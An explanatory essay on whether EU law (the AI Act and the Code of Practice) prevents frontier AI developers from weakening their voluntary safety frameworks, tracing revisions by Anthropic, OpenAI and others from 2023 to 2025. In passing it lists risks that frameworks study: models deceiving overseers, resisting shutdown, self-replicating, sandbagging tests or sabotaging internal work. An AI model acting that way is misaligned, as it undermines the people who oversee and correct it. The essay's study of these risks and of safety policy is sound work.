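# Whether EU law stops AI developers from weakening their frontier safety frameworks

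## Voluntary frameworks, the EU rules, and what "ratchet" means

A voluntary safety framework is a document in which an AI company sets out which dangerous capabilities it will test its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Most of the companies that publish one are frontier developers, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. By December 2025 there were twelve, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. No law required Anthropic to write its policy, and a company can rewrite a framework it adopted voluntarily. Several companies did so in 2024, 2025 and 2026, and some of the new versions promised less than the old ones.

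Over the same years, the European Union introduced the AI Act, in force since August 2024, and a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, which cover the same companies. Supporters of these rules argue that they work as a ratchet, meaning that developers can tighten their safety commitments but can no longer weaken them. Whether they are right depends on whether EU law stops a developer from weakening its safety framework.

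### The parts of a safety framework

Most frameworks have four parts, and the risk of biological weapons, the most common case, shows how they fit together. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that the leading developers set up. Its *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) found that most published frameworks use slight variations of the same core threshold, which is whether a model could significantly help people with little scientific training to obtain, produce or use a biological threat.

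The capability threshold is the level of ability at which the developer has to act. In Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" biological and chemical threshold if it gives a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating a known threat. That help is measured against what the person could have done with the tools of 2021.

An evaluation tests whether a model has reached a capability threshold. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, Anthropic ran uplift trials, which measure how much access to the model helps novices. It also gave the model a standard set of biology questions and tested how well it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen.

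Safeguards are the measures a developer puts in place once a model crosses the threshold. Some limit what users can get out of the model, and others protect its weights (the numerical files that make it up) from theft.

The last element is the rule on whether to proceed. OpenAI committed not to deploy a model at the High level until safeguards had sufficiently minimised the risk. For its "Critical" level, which covers a model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, it also required safeguards during development, whether or not it planned a release.

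A developer can weaken any of these. It can shorten the tests, drop a security control, or change "we will not deploy until" to "we will consider". Raising the threshold is the least conspicuous way. If OpenAI redefined "novice" as someone with a doctorate in biology, its framework would keep every safeguard and every promise not to deploy, but fewer models would trigger them.

METR also found that nine of the twelve frameworks contained conditions for halting deployment, eight contained conditions for halting development, and all twelve contained a procedure for revising the framework. A company can therefore loosen its framework without breaking it, as long as it follows that procedure.

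### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

AI companies first jointly committed to safety frameworks at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, when the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024, archived by AGORA). Each company promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework was to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, explain how the company would keep its models below them, and describe what it would do if it could not. In the extreme, the companies undertook "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

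Under the same text, the companies' approaches "may evolve in the future" because the science was still developing, and a company that changed its approach would publish an update with its reasons. On a plain reading, a company could raise a threshold, explain why, and still comply with what it had agreed in Seoul. The commitments were voluntary and named no body with the power to check compliance or punish breaches.

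Four more companies joined later. Some companies did not keep even the basic promise to publish a framework. Six of the original sixteen (IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai) had none on METR's December 2025 list.

### The AI Act, the Code and the AI Office

The AI Act is a regulation, so it binds companies directly in every member state. Most of its text concerns AI systems in particular uses, such as hiring or medical devices, but one chapter deals with general-purpose models. All providers of these models have some duties on documentation and copyright policy. Providers have heavier duties if their models pose systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Article 55 requires these providers to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious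 incidents and keep the models secure (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*). It does not require them to write a safety framework.

That obligation comes from the Code. The European Commission's official page, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, describes the Code as a voluntary tool that independent experts prepared to help companies comply with the Act. Of its three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, only the last matters for frontier risks. A developer that signs the safety chapter (a signatory) must write a Safety and Security Framework (the Code Framework), follow it, keep it up to date and give it to the AI Office. The Commission and the AI Board, where the member states are represented, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance.

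A provider may stay outside the Code, but it must then show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *EU AI Act* (2025), said the provider bears the burden of proof. It expected the AI Office, for practical reasons, to look for standards comparable to the Code's, but added that holding an outsider to the Code itself would undermine the Code's voluntary nature. According to the firm, the Commission can still fine a signatory, but will take its commitments under the Code into account when setting the amount.

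The same article credited the Code with "general validity", a status the Commission could once grant to a code across the whole EU. That is out of date, because a simplification law known as the AI Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, amended the Act in July 2026 and removed that power from the article on codes of practice. The Commission now assesses whether a code covers the duties in the Act and publishes the result. Under *Article 56*, it may still write common rules of its own if the AI Office finds a code inadequate.

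The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. The Commission has exclusive competence over these models, so a developer that weakens its Code Framework answers to it rather than to a national regulator. The Office also chairs a taskforce of signatories that works on applying the Code consistently.

### Who signed

As of September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI, IBM and Cohere. Many of the others are smaller firms for which the safety chapter has no practical effect, because it concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety chapter. It is in the same position as the full signatories on safety frameworks, but has to prove its compliance on transparency and copyright in some other way.

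Meta refused to sign in July 2025 and is still not on the list of signatories. In August 2026, *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti* (De Biase, 2026) reported that Meta had accepted a European code, but that is a separate code on transparency about AI-generated content and does not address severe risks.

Of the sixteen companies that made the Seoul promise in May 2024, eight have signed the whole Code and xAI has signed one chapter. Meta, G42, Inflection AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai have signed none of it. Any of these seven that offers a model with systemic risk in the EU has the same duties under Article 55 as a signatory, without the Code's detailed account of how to meet them.

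### Three dates

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. From that date it could demand information or access to a model, order a recall, or impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms this date for the law as amended. The Omnibus postponed large parts of the AI Act that concern high-risk AI systems, but it did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

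The grace period for old models gives the leading developers limited protection, because they release new models several times a year and the duties apply to each new model immediately. The gap between the first two dates matters more, because a developer that loosened its framework between August 2025 and August 2026 was already subject to the duties, but the Commission could not yet fine it.

### Four things "ratchet" can mean

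People who call the EU rules a ratchet may mean different legal mechanisms. There are at least four, and a law can contain any one of them without the others. Each example below is an invented law with a single rule.

| Test | What the law requires | A law with only this rule |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum content | A framework must contain certain things, whatever its author prefers | Every framework must have a biological-weapons threshold; a developer that also has one for cyberattacks may delete it |
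| Non-regression rule | A new version may not be weaker than the old one | No revision may remove a safeguard; a developer that never named any has nothing to keep |
| Duty to follow | The developer must do what its framework commits it to | Developers must keep their promises; one that finds a promise inconvenient may strike it out first |
| Duty to disclose changes | The developer must report or publish each revision | Developers must publish every new version within a month; the new version may be a blank page |

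All four exist in real texts. The Code sets a good deal of minimum content. For example, a signatory must define risk tiers, which are levels of model capability that help decide whether a risk is acceptable, and at least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. California's Senate Bill 53, a state law that METR quotes beside the Code, imposes a duty to follow by requiring a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. The Seoul text includes a promise of disclosure but has no legal force.

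EU lawmakers are also familiar with non-regression rules. The European Union's Omnibus lets the Commission relax some requirements for high-risk systems where other product laws already cover the same matters, on the condition, stated in its preamble, that the level of protection "is not reduced". This condition applies to the Commission and does not limit how a developer may revise its own framework, but it shows what such a limit could look like if legislators wanted one.

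Of the four, only the non-regression rule is a ratchet in the strict sense, and even that rule does little without a duty to follow the framework, since a developer could keep a strict framework on paper and ignore it. Minimum content sets a floor, and how much weakening it prevents depends on how high the floor is. A developer that has promised far more than the law requires can drop all of the excess and still comply. Disclosure prevents nothing directly, but it gives regulators, customers and journalists the chance to object, and its effect depends on how much force their objections have.

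A legislator might hesitate to impose a strict ratchet for three reasons. The first, which the companies gave in Seoul, is that the science is young, and a threshold that looked sensible in 2023 may turn out to measure the wrong thing. Second, a company that can never take back a promise will be careful to promise little. Third, somebody would have to judge whether a framework had become weaker overall, which is hard when a single revision adds a threshold for cyberattacks, shortens the biological tests and rewrites the rule on deployment.

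The document a rule covers also matters. A signatory may keep the voluntary safety framework it wrote for the public separate from the Code Framework it gives to the AI Office. The Code could then pass all four tests for the Code Framework and still leave the company free to rewrite its public framework.

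## How developers loosened their frameworks, 2023 to mid-2025

Between September 2023 and the Code's publication in July 2025, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy three times. Google revised its Frontier Safety Framework in February 2025, and OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework that April. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models did not yet apply, so no EU rule prevented these revisions.

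In this period, critics accused the companies of three different things, often without distinguishing them. Sometimes a company weakened a promise in its framework, sometimes it broke a promise that was still in the text, and sometimes it published a document late or never. Each problem needs a different law, since a non-regression rule would stop a company from weakening its text but wouldn't make it publish a missing safety report.

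### Anthropic's first policy, September 2023

Anthropic built its policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the American biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens. It placed its models at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic (2023) committed to pausing training or delaying release whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for the level a model had reached.

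The policy also required the board to approve each change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a say in how Anthropic is run. Anthropic would write the change into the document before acting on it. It expected most updates to be incremental, and described only one situation in which it might loosen the restrictions substantially. This was an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, in which AI could help with the defence. Even then, Anthropic would act only in consultation with governments and would argue its case in public as far as possible.

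Ordinary commercial rivalry did not qualify. In a footnote on measuring risk, Anthropic ruled out counting other companies' language models as part of the existing level of danger, because that would invite a "race to the bottom". It reasoned that a catastrophic risk from another company's model would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's model to pose one.

### Version 2, October 2024

Thirteen months later Anthropic replaced the emergency clause with a broader one, in a footnote to the paragraph on policy changes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024). The new clause applies if another developer passes a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that poses a serious risk to the world. In that case Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own contribution to the risk would be small. It would then acknowledge the overall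 level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

Anthropic's 2024 framework contained the first broad competitor clause, a provision that lets a developer lower its safeguards if a rival proceeds without comparable ones. Anthropic widened the trigger and also changed its reason for loosening. In 2023 it had cited defence, since AI might help stop a reckless actor, but in 2024 it cited marginal risk, the idea that one more model adds little to a danger the world already faces.

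That argument has some merit. If a model that can teach novices to make a pathogen is already on sale without protections, a second developer that withholds its own, better-guarded model does little for public safety and loses customers to the more careless company. But every developer can make the same argument, and each judges for itself whether the condition is met. Once one company has dropped its safeguards, a second may follow, and a third can then point to both, though each step looks small compared with the one before.

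Anthropic kept part of its 2023 reasoning. To test whether a model helped people build weapons, it still compared the model with the online resources available in 2023, so a rival's newer model did not move the threshold. A rival's conduct could lower only the safeguards that Anthropic applied once its own model had crossed the threshold.

Anthropic published a change log with version 2, describing what it considered the most notable changes. The competitor clause does not appear in the log. The table compares several weakened commitments in the two versions and shows which of these changes appear in the log. "Effective compute" is Anthropic's measure of how much computing power and better algorithms have together improved a model.

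| Subject | Version 1, September 2023 | Version 2, October 2024 | In the change log? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals | Substantial loosening only in an "extreme emergency" | Lower safeguards possible if a rival lacks equivalent ones | No |
| Timing of tests | Every three months, and at every fourfold rise in effective compute | After six months of improvements, or a fourfold rise | Yes, with a reason |
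| Safety margin | Tests set to trigger slightly below the level of concern, with a sixfold buffer | Informal forecasts of how far a model may improve | Yes, with a reason |
| Self-replication | Early signs lead to ASL-3 | A "checkpoint" that leads to more testing | Yes, with a reason |
| Theft of weights by states | Impossible without significant expense | Attacks by states that specifically target Anthropic are out of scope | Yes, as a clarification |
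| Cyberattacks | One of the areas of misuse that could lead to ASL-3 | Ongoing assessment, with no threshold | No |

Anthropic gave mostly practical reasons. It said that testing every three months had pushed its teams to test often rather than thoroughly, and that the science of evaluation was too immature to support a precise buffer. It had also concluded that the self-replication abilities it worried about in 2023 did not justify ASL-3 safeguards. These reasons may be true, but outsiders could not check them because the evidence was inside the company.

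Anthropic also tightened the policy. It added a threshold for models that could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher or dramatically speed up AI development. It promised to give the board and the Trust written reports on capabilities and safeguards before a release. Anthropic also gave staff an anonymous channel for reporting breaches and committed to a roughly annual outside review of whether it had followed its own procedures. It kept its central commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

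Anthropic published version 2 with a list of changes and reasons for most of them. The change to the competitor clause was arguably the most consequential loosening in the document, but a reader could find it only by comparing a footnote with the older text.

### Breaking the first version

On the day it published version 2, Anthropic disclosed on its public update page that it had not fully followed version 1. Its latest round of tests had finished three days late. It had replaced the provisional autonomy tests without updating the policy, although an ambiguous passage could be read to require an update. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as prompting it to reason step by step. In one domain, the tests had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer.

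Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it deserves some credit for disclosing them voluntarily. Failing to follow a framework is different from weakening it, but for three of the four lapses, Anthropic then changed or clarified the requirement it had missed. It doubled the interval between tests, resolved the ambiguous passage and dropped the fixed buffer. A company whose only legal duty was to follow its framework could do the same every year.

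### The Paris deadline, February 2025

Meta and xAI published their first frameworks around the time of the Paris summit, the deadline companies had accepted in Seoul. Google revised its own that month, adding recommended security levels for its capability thresholds and an approach to models that might deceive the people overseeing them. It also wrote that its adoption of the framework's protections might depend on whether similar organisations adopted similar ones. This trigger is looser than Anthropic's because it doesn't require a rival to have done anything dangerous.

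Meta's threshold depended on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, which required comparing it with other tools. On a plain reading, Meta's model could stay below the threshold if a rival's model already gave the same help. Anthropic had ruled out that comparison in 2023.

xAI's document was only a draft. The company promised a finished version within three months and missed its own date, as the Midas Project, a watchdog group that scored companies on their Seoul promises, pointed out. xAI had not weakened anything by being late, but until it finished the document there was little to hold it to.

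OpenAI already had a framework and used the summit to explain it. In an update dated 7 February, OpenAI (2025) repeated one of the framework's central rules, that it would continue developing a model only if the model scored "high" or below with safeguards in place. About two months later, it replaced the scoring system behind that rule.

### OpenAI's new framework, April 2025

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework as a beta in December 2023 and called it "a living document" (OpenAI, 2023). Its four risk categories were cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported at the time that OpenAI rated a model from "low" to "critical" in each category and could release it only if the rating after safeguards was "medium" or lower.

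OpenAI published version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) on 15 April 2025. It sets two levels, High and Critical, based on what a model can do before safeguards are applied. It requires safeguards at both levels and commits OpenAI to halting further development of a Critical model until the company has specified safeguards for it.

Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported for Fortune that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models, where previously it could release nothing rated above "medium". The change is smaller than this suggests, because the old limit applied to the risk remaining after safeguards, while the new rating describes a model before safeguards. Under the old system, OpenAI could also release a dangerous model if safeguards brought its score down to medium. But OpenAI did give up the fixed ceiling on remaining risk. An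 internal Safety Advisory Group now recommends whether safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject its recommendation.

In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) analysed which actions the framework demands and which it only encourages or allows. The conclusion in their title is harsh, since the framework has several firm "require" and "halt" provisions, but it has some support because OpenAI's leadership has the final say.

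#### Persuasion and other demoted risks

OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the post announcing the revision, lists the replacements: the company's rules for how its models should behave, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Almost all of these work after release, whereas the old framework required a persuasion rating beforehand.

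OpenAI's general reason was that it would now track a risk only if the risk was plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI did not explain in the post which of these criteria persuasion fails. An AI safety researcher who did not work for OpenAI, and who spoke to Goldman and Kahn anonymously, defended the decision, saying that persuasion is hard to test before release and is a vaguer danger than help with a biological weapon. Oren Etzioni, the former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the decision a mistake, given how persuasive language models were becoming. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said it would be troubling if companies gave risks a lower priority just as their models came closer to posing them.

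The anonymous researcher's point about measurement has some force. Anthropic had given a similar reason for leaving persuasion out of its 2024 policy, saying it did not yet understand the risk well enough. But a risk that is hard to measure can still be serious, and EU drafters disagreed with leaving it out. The Code requires signatories to assess harmful manipulation.

Other demotions attracted less attention. OpenAI narrowed the weapons category to biological and chemical threats, and moved nuclear and radiological ones to a new list of "research categories", where it is still working out what the danger is and how to test for it. It also moved two parts of the old autonomy category to that list: a model's ability to act for long periods without direction, and its ability to replicate itself and resist shutdown. The remaining part, AI that speeds up AI research, kept its full status.

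#### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm rigorously that the risk landscape had changed. It would also have to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, conclude that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective" than the other developer's.

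OpenAI thus bound itself more tightly than Anthropic had in 2024, because Anthropic had set no minimum for the safeguards that would remain. The third of OpenAI's four conditions is the weakest. If a rival has already released an unprotected model, almost any change OpenAI makes will look small next to the existing danger, so the condition may be met in exactly the cases where it should restrain OpenAI.

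Goldman and Kahn also wrote that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had released a similar one. This goes further than the clause in the announcement, which mentions only a rival's "high-risk" system, although OpenAI did not rule it out. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the company, told them the clause was a sign that nothing OpenAI promises on safety is "carved in stone". Max Tegmark, head of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, saw a race to the bottom speeding up.

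#### Fine-tuned models

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, complained that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models that someone has trained further for a particular purpose. Further training can undo a model's safety training. Anthropic assumed in 2023 that this could "almost certainly" be done for less than one per cent of the original cost of training. Tests of the original model may therefore reveal little about how the fine-tuned one will behave.

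Adler accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he also said that he was glad to see the framework updated and that the company had not been obliged to update it. "Quietly" is reasonable for the point he raised, because the announcement lists the main changes without mentioning fine-tuned models. It does not fit the revision as a whole, because OpenAI openly announced the competitor clause and the removal of persuasion, and journalists found both in the announcement within a day.

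#### What OpenAI tightened, and what it did not publish

The new version is stricter in places. OpenAI promised to produce Safeguards Reports, which explain how it protects a model and checks that the protection works, and to use them in release decisions. It required protections against misaligned behaviour, where a model acts against its developers' intentions, before a model with High cyber capabilities could be widely used inside the company. It also began research on models that deliberately underperform in tests or undermine the safeguards around them. Several safety experts praised the clearer categories and the attention to these newer risks.

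OpenAI justified the revision partly by saying that it now improved models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and wanted automated tests that could keep up, alongside slower expert studies. Critics had reason to be wary, since The Decoder noted that the new framework followed reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Unless a framework sets how long a review must take, a company can shorten its reviews without changing the framework.

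The same week, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, explaining that it was not a frontier model. OpenAI had promised to publish its findings "with each frontier model release", so by its own classification it broke no promise. Bogen objected that companies were using technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish evaluations of powerful models. A rule against weakening the framework would not have prevented this, because OpenAI could leave the text unchanged and decide that a model fell outside it.

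### Anthropic before its first ASL-3 model, spring 2025

Anthropic changed its policy twice more in the weeks before it first had to apply the ASL-3 standard. In 2023 it had promised to define the next level, ASL-4, before training its first ASL-3 model. By version 2 it instead promised to assess such a model against ASL-4 thresholds before deploying it, which gave it more time. In version 2.1, of 31 March 2025, it dropped the general commitment to define each level's tests by the time it reached the level below.

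Anthropic explained in the policy's change log that dangerous capabilities do not naturally come in discrete levels, so the commitment added needless complexity. It would instead reconsider all its thresholds each time it upgraded its safeguards. The loss was modest, because the same revision partly achieved the old commitment's aim. It added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop weapons, and it split the AI research threshold in two. Anthropic states plainly in the change log that it dropped the commitment, but the summary on its update page describes "minor updates" and mentions only the replacement.

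Version 2.2 followed on 14 May and narrowed the insider threats that ASL-3 security had to cover. ASL-3 requires strong protection against attempts to steal a model's weights, including attempts by employees. In version 2, Anthropic had promised controls against "most insider risk", excluding only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In the new footnote, it promises protection against "basic insider risk" and excludes all "sophisticated" insiders, whether or not a state is behind them.

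Anthropic's new definitions classify insiders by their access rather than their skill. A basic insider has no access to "systems that process model weights", while a sophisticated insider has such access or can request it for a limited time. The requirement therefore excludes even an ordinary engineer with that access, although the main text of the policy still lists internal employees among the attackers it covers. Anthropic did not explain which systems it meant or how many of its staff could use them, so outsiders cannot tell whether the exclusion applies to a handful of people or a large part of the technical workforce.

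Eight days later, on 22 May, Anthropic announced in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 protections* (2025) that it had put the ASL-3 standards into effect for the first time.

Anthropic gave two reasons for narrowing the requirement. It said the weapons danger came from large numbers of people using an unprotected model, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak (a way of tricking a model past its safeguards) that works on every kind of request than from theft by a few employees. It said the danger from automated AI research was that a model might sabotage work inside the company, which could happen without anyone stealing the model.

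Critics found the second reason less convincing than the first. A model that can do a researcher's work would also help a less careful developer or a hostile state that obtained a copy. The ASL-3 standard has to protect every model from its own threshold up to the next, including models much stronger than the first to qualify. Outside hackers also often get in by using a compromised employee's access, so a company that does not protect against its own insiders may be less safe against criminals too.

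They also found the timing suspicious and asked whether Anthropic had lowered the requirement because it could not meet the old one. If Anthropic did not meet the old requirement once it could no longer rule out ASL-3 capabilities, and had no adequate temporary measures in place, it would have broken its policy before weakening it. Anthropic has published nothing that settles the question.

The complaint that Anthropic made this change quietly is weaker. It posted the new version with a marked-up comparison, noted the change on its update page and gave its reasons in the change log. Calling it a "minor revision" understated the change, given how many employees the new definition might exclude, but anyone who followed the page could see what had changed.

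The better complaint is that nobody had time to respond. Outsiders can influence a safety policy only if they can argue about it before it takes effect, and by 14 May the ASL-3 standard was about to apply. Anthropic had promised to publish each new version before any change took effect, but had not said how long before. The defence of late changes is that a company understands a risk best when it is about to face it, and that under a voluntary policy it is entitled to act on its own judgement.

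## The case for legal rules and the drafting of the Code, 2024 to July 2025

While Anthropic and OpenAI rewrote their frameworks in 2024 and 2025, thirteen independent experts were drafting the Code for the European Commission. Supporters of the new rules argue that companies will always be free to rewrite a voluntary framework, and that law can stop them from weakening it. Different supporters make different parts of the argument, which in full has three premises and a conclusion:

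1. Competition pushes AI companies to loosen their safety commitments.
2. A company can withdraw a voluntary commitment at little cost.
3. A legal duty binds a company's rivals as well, so the company does not fall behind by keeping it.
4. Therefore legal rules hold safety commitments in place.

### Competition and cheap promises

*Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* gives the usual account of competitive pressure, in which a cautious company slows down to carry out the assessments it promised, while a less scrupulous one skips them and gets ahead. Siméon Campos, founder of SaferAI, which rates companies' safety frameworks, gave a less dramatic explanation in *The EU Code of Practice* (2025). He said that companies rank other work above safety, though they do not hate it. His example was the email addresses that companies set up for reporting vulnerabilities after making pledges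 at the White House in 2023. Someone later tested the addresses, and as Campos remembered it, almost none of the companies fixed the problems.

The two explanations call for different laws. If a company drops a safeguard because a rival is catching up, the law has to bind the rival, but if the company never gets round to the work, a rule with a penalty helps even when it binds no other company.

The revisions of 2024 and 2025 only partly support the competitive explanation. Anthropic and OpenAI both wrote competitor clauses, so they expected pressure from rivals. But they gave practical reasons, such as tests that were hard to carry out well, for most of their other changes.

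There is stronger evidence that developers can easily withdraw their promises. Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, argued that developers' voluntary commitments are often vague and "rarely genuinely constraining". His *Problems in the AI Eval Political Economy* is mainly about safety tests that have no consequences. He argued that companies publish worrying results and release the model anyway, which makes the next result easier to ignore. On this view, breaking or diluting one promise also makes it easier to break or dilute the next.

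Campos's example was Anthropic's narrowing of its insider-threat requirement in May 2025. He too suspected that Anthropic had not been ready to meet the old requirement. He thought changing a commitment was better than violating it, but he disliked Anthropic's explanation that it had changed its mind about the risk. If his suspicion is right, Anthropic avoided a demanding requirement and faced only some public criticism.

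### Whether the law binds the rivals that matter

The AI Act's duties also apply to providers that have not signed the Code, so the law binds rivals in the EU market. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under these duties. Most of those providers compete directly with one another.

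Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, contrasted the "soft power" behind earlier pledges, such as those made in Seoul, with the penalties behind the Code. Prović worked as a policy officer at the AI Office, so this is partly an insider's view of the Office's powers. Campos offered some informal evidence that companies care about the difference. Their representatives had told him, to his surprise, that the Code was a much higher priority for them than the Seoul commitments.

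He expected the least careful companies to "play hardball" and do as little as they could get away with, and he thought the EU alone would struggle to stop them. He was therefore more hopeful that the Code would improve the best companies' practice than the worst companies'. This is a problem for the argument, because the rival that a cautious company fears most is probably one of the careless ones. If the law binds careful companies more tightly than careless ones, it may even widen the gap between them that creates the competitive pressure.

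In AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), Henry Papadatos made the supporters' case two days after the Commission published the Code, but admitted a similar weakness. Many frontier developers spend far more than they earn, so they might treat a fine of 3% of turnover as a cost of doing business. He thought the Code's success would largely depend on how much political will and money the Commission put into enforcement.

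His strongest point in the Code's favour was that companies must define their risk tiers in advance, so they decide which levels of capability are unacceptable before they have a finished model and a launch date. He conceded that companies still choose how to categorise the levels and which risks to accept.

Anthropic also described the Code as a baseline when it announced it intended to sign, and said the Code's mandatory frameworks build on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

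A legal baseline supports only a weaker conclusion, because a company can still withdraw any promise that goes beyond it. The strength of the argument therefore depends on what the drafters managed to write into the Code.

### From the first draft to the third

The EU chose to use a code as a compromise between the European Parliament, which wanted a comprehensive legal framework for general-purpose models, and other lawmakers, who did not. According to Euronews (2024), they settled on a law that leaves the details of the duties to codes and technical standards, an approach Commissioner Thierry Breton borrowed from the EU's 2022 Code of Practice on Disinformation. Technical standards usually take years to write, and the duties were due to apply in August 2025, so the Code had to come first.

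The AI Office chose the thirteen chairs and vice-chairs, nine of whom worked on the safety chapter. Matthias Samwald, an Austrian professor, chaired the group on risk assessment. Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known AI researchers, chaired the group on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake, a technology policy specialist at Stanford, chaired the one on governance. About a thousand people took part in the first plenary, according to *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Model providers also had separate workshops with the chairs. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reported that civil society groups accused the drafters of giving American technology companies privileged access.

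The AI Office published the first draft of the Code on 14 November 2024. *EU AI Act unpacked #19* (2024), a commentary by the law firm Freshfields, noted that the draft contained obligations not in the AI Act. Another commentary, *On the EU AI Code of Practice*, found that in many places the draft only hinted at answers to the questions it raised, though the commentary credited the drafters with admitting this. The draft drew 354 written responses.

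The second draft followed on 19 December, and the drafters asked for comments by 15 January. It drew 336 responses. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* raised a different concern about this version: ambiguous legal provisions left the AI Office wide discretion over how to apply them.

#### Dropping the performance indicators

In March 2025 the chairs presented the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). It had sixteen commitments for providers of models with systemic risk, and the first was to adopt and implement a framework. The chairs dropped key performance indicators (KPIs), which are measures of whether a company is keeping a commitment. They wrote that they had "sharpened" the commitments on reporting instead, and told readers not to expect KPIs in the final version.

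Article 56 of the AI Act told the AI Office to aim for codes that included such indicators "as appropriate", so the drafters were free to leave them out, but the lawmakers had expected at least some. The chairs did not say who had asked for the change. They said the draft as a whole was meant to streamline, clarify and simplify, and that they had taken account of feedback on the previous version. Companies had an obvious interest in avoiding fixed numbers and had regular access to the chairs, but that is only circumstantial evidence that they pressed for the change.

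There was also a respectable argument for dropping them. One principle of the third draft was to avoid unnecessary proxies and metrics, because companies can satisfy a proxy without achieving its purpose. For example, a company could meet a rule requiring a hundred hours of testing by testing poorly for a hundred hours. Campos praised the Code for placing detailed measures under broad goals, such as keeping risk acceptable, which he said makes it harder for a company to game any single measure.

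The choice made weakening harder to detect, because the AI Office has to judge whether what a company reports doing was enough. With a fixed indicator, the Office could have seen that a company had gone from 100 hours to 50.

#### The final text

Some critics still found the third draft too strict. An April article on Verfassungsblog (2025), a forum for constitutional law, argued that the draft went beyond the obligations in the AI Act and that the Commission would exceed its powers by approving it unchanged. The Act's 2 May deadline passed without a final version. Forty-six chief executives signed a letter asking for a two-year pause in the duties on general-purpose models, and the American government also objected to the Code. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi said in Tech Policy Press' *How the EU's Voluntary AI Code Is Testing Industry and Regulators Alike* that the way Brussels talked about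 technology regulation had completely changed within a year.

The Commission published the final Code on 10 July 2025 without pausing the duties. The safety chapter had ten commitments, down from sixteen, but the commitment on frameworks was, if anything, firmer. Signatories had to describe the measures they implement, rather than those they "intend to adopt" as in the March draft, and their framework had to be "state-of-the-art". The final version also listed updating the framework as a separate step.

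The biggest loss was in whistleblower protection. Campos said it appeared in all three drafts and called its removal one of the Code's biggest failures. He guessed that a large company had pushed for the cut but said he was not sure. Prović pointed out that the final text refers only to the existing EU whistleblowing directive, which probably does not protect employees in the United States, where most frontier developers are based. Employees are often the only people who can tell that a company is ignoring its own framework. The chairs evidently thought the gap was serious, because on the day the Code was published they urged the AI Office to set up a dedicated, anonymous reporting channel.

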